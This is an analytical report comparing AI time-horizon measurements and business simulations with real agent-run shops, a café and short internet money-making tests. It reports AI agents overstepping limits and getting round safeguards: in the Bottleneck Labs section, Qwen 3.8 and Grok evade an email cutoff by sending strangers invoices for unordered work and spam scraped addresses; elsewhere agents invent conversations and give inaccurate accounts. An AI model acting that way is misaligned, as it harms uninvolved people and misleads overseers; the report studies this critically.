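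Suppose an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work. With a 12-hour horizon, it would get through any one hour 94% of the time and a ten-hour job 56% of the time. With a 40-hour horizon, the success rates would be 98% and 84%. An agent that made fewer mistakes per hour would be better at both running a shop and programming.

METR's data fit this picture only partly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. A longer horizon therefore seems to come partly from learning to do new kinds of task, and that may not help with kinds METR doesn't test.

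Scores in business simulations have risen too. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Vending-Bench 2 and the highest mean score in *CEO Arena*. But Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differed.

The best evidence on messier work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the company's agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents are therefore improving at real work, but they succeed less often than METR's figures suggest. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at about the time METR's update put Astra's horizon at a work week. Success also varied widely with the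 kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the software that serves models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. He estimates that agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while forecasts based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave the forecasts three or four times as long as his estimates.

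### What a contest adds

Research tasks at OpenAI, unlike contests, have no opponents. Contests also differ from METR's tasks in several ways, most basically in having no fixed human completion time. A chess game ends when the clock or the position ends it, and a simulated year ends on day 365 regardless of how well the player does. Two people spent four and ten hours on FM-Bench, but those times only measure how quickly they played. METR defines a task's length as the time a competent person needs to succeed. If success means finishing ahead of 15 rival clubs, many people would never succeed, however long they spent.

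The difficulty also depends on the opponent. Beating a grandmaster at chess is harder than beating a beginner, though the rules are the same and the games take about as long. None of METR's original tasks involved other autonomous agents, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its researchers as saying that competing with such agents would probably make a task harder. Running a business also requires careful use of limited resources and punishes mistakes. The researchers acknowledged that few of their tasks require such care and that very few punish mistakes.

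Attacks on computer networks come closer to a contest because the victim wants to stop them. METR's tests include cybersecurity tasks, but these have no live defender, so an attacker can keep using a stolen password, and an expert can be timed on the same attack. A defender might cancel the password after the first suspicious login. The attacker would then have to find another way in, and stealth would be worth the extra time. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated attacks against networks. Success in these tests is evidence about contests only if a live defender responds during the attack. Otherwise, like success on METR's tasks, it shows that an agent can complete a long chain of technical steps. Running the same attack with and without a defender would measure how much the defender affects the agent's performance.

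Feedback is slower too. A programmer who breaks something can often find out within seconds by running a test, but an operator who overprices water may need weeks of sales to be sure. Meanwhile, the weather changes and rivals cut their prices, making the cause of weak sales harder to identify. Slow feedback also affects how models improve, because reinforcement learning works well where software can check an answer and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other tasks may not have sped up as much.

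METR's recent tests of judgement support the same conclusion. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strategic judgement may likewise lag behind software skill. GPT-6 Astra has a long time horizon in software but did worse than chance at spotting the scoreboard traps in Freeciv. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, was one of four models that together won only three of 23 games of Civilization VI.

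Finally, both sides of a contest may improve, so a flat win rate doesn't show that gains in software failed to carry over. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon were worth 100 Elo points in some business game. A model one doubling ahead of its rival would win 64% of the time. If both models doubled their horizons, it would still win 64% of the time, even though both had become better players. Playing the new model against the old, unchanged rival would test whether the gains carried over. If the new model led that rival by three doublings, it should win about 85% of the time. If it won only 64%, most of the gain in software would not have carried over to the game.

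### Why dollars don't convert into task length

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the market's rules the same for every model, so its results can show whether newer models do better at the same business. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the results of models that set a new record at release. In the September 2026 copy of its page, the line rises by $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit).

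That fit doesn't establish that progress is linear, because records can only go up and a straight line fits most rising sequences quite well. A line fitted to 1, 2, 4 and 8 has an R² of 0.92, even though the numbers double each time. The slope also depends on which models are included. For Chinese models alone, Andon Labs finds a slope of $1,047 a month and projects that they will overtake Western models in October 2027. That date is a weak forecast, because a group that is catching up may slow down once it has caught up.

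Even if the line is right, its doubling time isn't constant. At $822 a month, it takes about ten months to go from $8,000 to $16,000 and about 19 to go from $16,000 to $32,000. METR's horizon, by contrast, has doubled at a roughly constant rate. This difference doesn't show that progress in business is slower, because the two scales measure different things. Every model on Vending-Bench 2 manages the same simulated year, so a model that earns twice as much hasn't completed a task twice as long.

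The dollar amounts also depend on choices that Andon Labs made. Doubling the number of customers, for example, would raise scores without any model improving. A single machine's sales are limited, and Andon Labs estimates that a good player could reach about $63,000. If the best score kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to go from Astra's $15,515 to that amount.

To convert dollars into task length, researchers would need to know how much skilled people earn from the simulated vending machine after different amounts of work, from a few hours to much longer. Suppose people averaged $8,000, about Opus 4.6's score, after ten hours. If they needed 15 hours to reach Astra's score of about $15,500, that score would correspond to a task 1.5 times as long as Opus 4.6's. If they needed 80 hours, the task would be eight times as long. Nobody has published these measurements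 for the vending business.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar attempt for AI research. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public competition to train a small language model faster, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. METR could make this comparison because it had estimated the cost of the human improvements, by interviewing two leading contributors and having a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. It still calls the human figure very uncertain.

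Equal steps on METR's own scale may not represent equal gains in skill either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models. He found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even an accurate conversion from dollars to hours would not show how much skill each extra hour represents.

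### Models with both scores

Few models have both a METR horizon and a published place in the top ten of Vending-Bench 2.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Interval | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5–40 hours | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a work week (third-hand) | – | $15,515 |

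Astra ranks first on both time horizon and vending score, but the other two models swap places. Their horizons are too uncertain for the swap to mean anything, and two unrelated rankings of three models would match completely one time in six. The vending ranking matches the models' release order exactly, so even a high correlation across many models could reflect release dates alone.

Models released within a few months of each other would make a better comparison, but METR hasn't measured all of them. The August copy of its page lists no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which ranked third and ninth on Vending-Bench 2 in September. Those two would be especially useful to compare because Opus 4.7 earned more alone, but GPT-5.5 reportedly beat it in the Arena. Their time horizons would show which result, if either, software skill predicts.

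## What happens when agents pursue real goals for weeks or months?

In a simulation, the designer decides how many customers there are and what they will pay. An agent running a real shop has to learn this from people, who may lie to it, lose interest or never come in. Since 2025, Andon Labs has put agents in charge of several real businesses, the first with Anthropic. Two other groups have given agents open-ended goals and internet access.

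### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs started Project Vend in 2025 by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The companies instructed the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's emails never reached the outside world, so part of the business was simulated.

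Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it priced badly and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave one away, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

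It also did not keep to its own decisions. An employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Nothing suggests that it had found a reason to bring them back, so this looks like strategy drift. A test that ended with the conversation would have missed the reversal.

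The oddest episode began on 31 March, when the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after working out that the date was 1 April. Its notes explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with security that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or exactly how the agent recovered. Agents in the original Vending-Bench rarely recovered from comparable breakdowns, but nobody in that test told them they were wrong.

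### More machines, newer models and better tools

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) puts total sales at more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, from over 500 users. The agents ran on six different models, and none made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

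One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. When asked whether this was viable, the agent estimated its costs at about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped keep them on track, and the agents also received a scheduled daily message prompting them to reflect on what they were doing. So some of the persistence in these businesses came from the people and software around the model.

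The second phase of Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's December 2025 account, the agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. A person still had to approve its purchases. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

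Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which used up much of the savings. Cash refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it said sales were $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, but its own figures gave a shortfall of $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management.

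It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools, the instructions and the customers' behavior changed too. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had grown tired of pressing the agent for deals, although some turned to other tricks, such as persuading it that the staff had elected one of them chief executive.

Anthropic wanted new opponents for the agent, so it let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The losses came to hundreds of dollars. The procedures that had worked with honest customers evidently did little to stop people determined to get things for nothing.

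### A shop in San Francisco

Within a year of the office vending machine, Andon Labs had moved on to a store and a café (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Its Claude-based agent, Luna, had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

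*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes early visitors finding empty windows, no price tags and a strange selection of goods, including two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and far too many candles. Andon Market advertised on its website that it had appeared on the front page of the New York Times.

In September a reporter from SFGATE, a local news site, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, according to an account quoted on Slashdot. To buy a soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order from Luna, which misheard "Olipop" as "lollipops". Screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The reporter complained that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. The shop's clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*,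 an engineering magazine, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He still called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility over time off.

The shop lost $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate the remaining money would last another seven or eight months, but the lease has about 31 months left. The ongoing rate may be lower, because a new shop spends a lot on its first stock and fittings.

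### A café in Stockholm

The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had instructions to run the place profitably. Mona arranged the permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two baristas. In the first week, 50 to 80 curious people came in each day, according to an AFP report published by NDTV as *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu*. PYMNTS ran its story under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

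The café's finances were less encouraging even then. It had taken in more than $5,700 since opening, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, according to an Associated Press report in Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*. Much of the spending went on one-time set-up costs.

Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026). Mona also messaged the baristas at night, forgot their holiday requests and asked them to pay for supplies themselves.

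Andon Labs blamed the errors on the model's limited context window, which made it lose track of earlier orders and decisions, according to Dnes.bg's version of the Associated Press report. That could explain the duplicate orders and lost holiday requests, but not putting canned tomatoes in a fresh sandwich, because avoiding that mistake doesn't require having a record of earlier decisions.

In June, Mona, the AI that runs a Stockholm café, told Nextgov/FCW that it wanted the café to have fresh food and friendly service, among other things (*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

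Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that Mona had stopped ordering any pastries or fresh food in the summer because some had to be thrown away unsold. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, groups of office workers and families asked for something to eat and walked out. This explanation is second-hand, and the article wrongly says the café opened in June. Tuutti's figures for purchases and running costs don't depend on it.

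If the explanation is right, a simple example shows the mistake. Suppose the café buys ten pastries a day for $1.50 each, sells six for $4 each and throws four away. It wastes 40% of the pastries but still makes $9 a day from them. Ordering none cuts the waste to zero but loses the $9, along with the coffee those customers would have bought. Pastry sales then stay at zero because there are none to sell, which can look like a lack of demand. GPT-5.5 made the same mistake when it replied that the café's opening hours were the best ones because nothing sold outside them. An experienced manager might bring the pastries back for a week to see what happened.

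### Open-ended goals on the internet

The non-profit Sage has run the AI Village since April 2025. Several models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a common goal for weeks while the public watches. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and the agents collected about $2,000 in roughly a month of short daily sessions. Viewers could talk to the agents then, so the total partly reflects public attention and human advice. One of the original four agents, GPT-4o, repeatedly paused itself for no clear reason, and Sage replaced it. The village still raised a respectable sum because the other agents kept working.

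Agents working alone did worse in one test, though it lasted only three days. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer, an email address and a bank account, and told it to make as much money as it could. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The seven accounts fell from $2,100 in total to $1,740.20, and the model calls cost about another $2,800, or $400 per agent.

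Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. Muse, a model from Meta, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The agents still made 27,053 tool calls, an average of almost 3,900 each, so they must have worked in bursts. Some waiting is reasonable after a business first emails customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which offered to repair companies' landing pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no reply. But with a fixed deadline and nothing sold, sleeping for 40 hours gives up more than half of the available time.

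The most persistent agents caused the most trouble. Grok 4.5 set up a résumé-rewriting service and collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from Hacker News, a technology forum. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 offered paid code reviews. When the email providers cut it off, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company Stripe would deliver the invoices by email. In its reasoning, it called this a legitimate sales action. Grok got around its limits the same way and billed people $81. Staff stopped both runs and voided the invoices. Most benchmarks would count this behavior as persistence, since both agents stayed on their assigned goal and overcame an obstacle, even though they did so by billing people who owed nothing.

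### How much weight the experiments can bear

The businesses differed in almost every respect, including how much people helped.

| Business | Period | Models | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | about a month, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | restocked, played the wholesaler | lost money |
| Andon Labs' seven machines | to August 2025 | six models | restocked, intervened regularly | over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
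| Project Vend, second phase | to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | restocked, approved purchases, undid bad deals | few loss-making weeks |
| San Francisco shop | April–September 2026 | Claude | served customers, approved decisions | $100,000 down to $60,000 |
| Stockholm café | April–November 2026 | Gemini, later an OpenAI model | made and served drinks | under ten purchases on most days |
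| Bottleneck Labs' test | 72 hours, 2026 | seven models | stopped two runs | $2,100 down to $1,740, no revenue |

Each shop is a single run. Even in E-Commerce Bench, where the market follows fixed rules, one model's results varied widely between runs. Weather, neighbours and luck also affect a real shop, so a second café with the same agent might have done much better or worse.

Kenh14 reports that Andon Labs also moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model during the experiment, to help the café run smoothly through the winter. By then the summer had ended, the novelty had worn off and the food had gone. Any of these changes could have cut sales, and the published reports don't show how much each one contributed.

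Human involvement makes the results look better in some ways and worse in others. The happy-hour agent cancelled orders only after someone had questioned the scheme and it had asked Andon Labs for guidance, so a fully independent agent would probably have lost more. A reviewer also blocked an embarrassing email to MIT. But an agent that can't see its shop or taste its food depends on what its staff choose to tell it. At the café, the baristas knew that customers were leaving hungry, but Mona had only their messages and a sales record.

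Publicity can both help and hurt an agent's results. It filled the café in its first week, so early sales are a poor guide to what a neighbourhood café with this menu would earn. It also attracts people who enjoy fooling the agent, and they would be rare in an ordinary shop. Andon Labs says people tried this several times a day on most of its office machines.

Andon Labs has commercial reasons to run these businesses even if they lose money, since a failing café still produces headlines and data. Its main work is testing models for AI companies before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and in September 2026 it opened its platform for agent-run organisations to outside users. But the company also publishes its agents' embarrassing mistakes, which makes its accounts easier to trust.

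The biggest gap is the lack of a human control. Nobody gave a human manager $100,000 and a three-year lease on the same street, and many new shops lose money in their first five months. Nor did anyone give seven people $300 and three days. Most would probably fail to build a business in that time, though some would earn something from odd jobs. A comparison matters less for mistakes like the eggs, since a person would know that a café without a stove can't boil them.

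### What simulations miss about persistence

Tests that use simulated businesses usually measure whether an agent keeps acting. At the café, the more damaging problem was a decision that stayed in place for months. Mona apparently stopped ordering fresh food in the summer and still hadn't reversed this by November, although Mona's June description of the café's purpose included fresh food. An agent can therefore stick to a rule and lose sight of the reason for it. A simulation could test for this by letting a sensible early decision become harmful later, but the designer has to think of it in advance.

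Real demand also fades as the novelty wears off, which most simulations don't include. Vending-Bench 2 includes seasons and weekends, but not customers who come once out of curiosity and never return. The café's agent had to notice that its first visitors came for the novelty and turn them into regulars before they lost interest.

People can also hide an agent's lapses. When Luna makes a pointless request, such as asking a clerk to remove an electrical cover it has mistaken for a loose coaster, the clerk can ignore it and serve the next customer. The shop stays open even when the agent manages it badly. MerchantBench can hide lapses too, because its simulated shop fills orders automatically while the agent does nothing.

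A benchmark that prompts an agent at every step can't show whether it would have acted without the prompt. FM-Bench stops the game hundreds of times and prompts the model for a decision, so a model can't sleep through a season. Muse Spark 1.1 came second of 15 models in FM-Bench's shared world. Bottleneck Labs let its agents decide when to act, and its Muse agent slept for 40 hours, though the two Muse models may not be the same version.

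### Where the real results disagree with the simulated ones

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made large profits in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation. In real businesses, Luna, which runs on a Claude model, lost 40% of its money in five months, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in Bottleneck Labs' test. The periods and businesses differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who relied on the simulated balances would have wrongly expected these businesses to make a profit.

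The simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench 2 has customers from the first day, but Sol had to find somebody who wanted a landing page repaired, and Luna had to give people on the street a reason to come in. CEO-Bench also requires agents to find customers, and more than half of its runs ended in bankruptcy. Its results resemble those of the real shops more than Vending-Bench 2's do.

These experiments don't contradict the order of models on any leaderboard, because none of them ranks models. No two models ran the same shop under the same conditions, Andon Labs reports its seven machines together, and none of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents earned any revenue.

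The real vending machines and the café had different results. In the second phase of Project Vend, losses mostly stopped when the models and tools improved, which fits Petersson's account that vending machines have become easy for newer models. The café then lost most of its customers under a model newer than any in Project Vend. One difference is that a vending machine sells sealed goods that last for months, while a café has to stock enough fresh food for lunch that it throws some away every evening.
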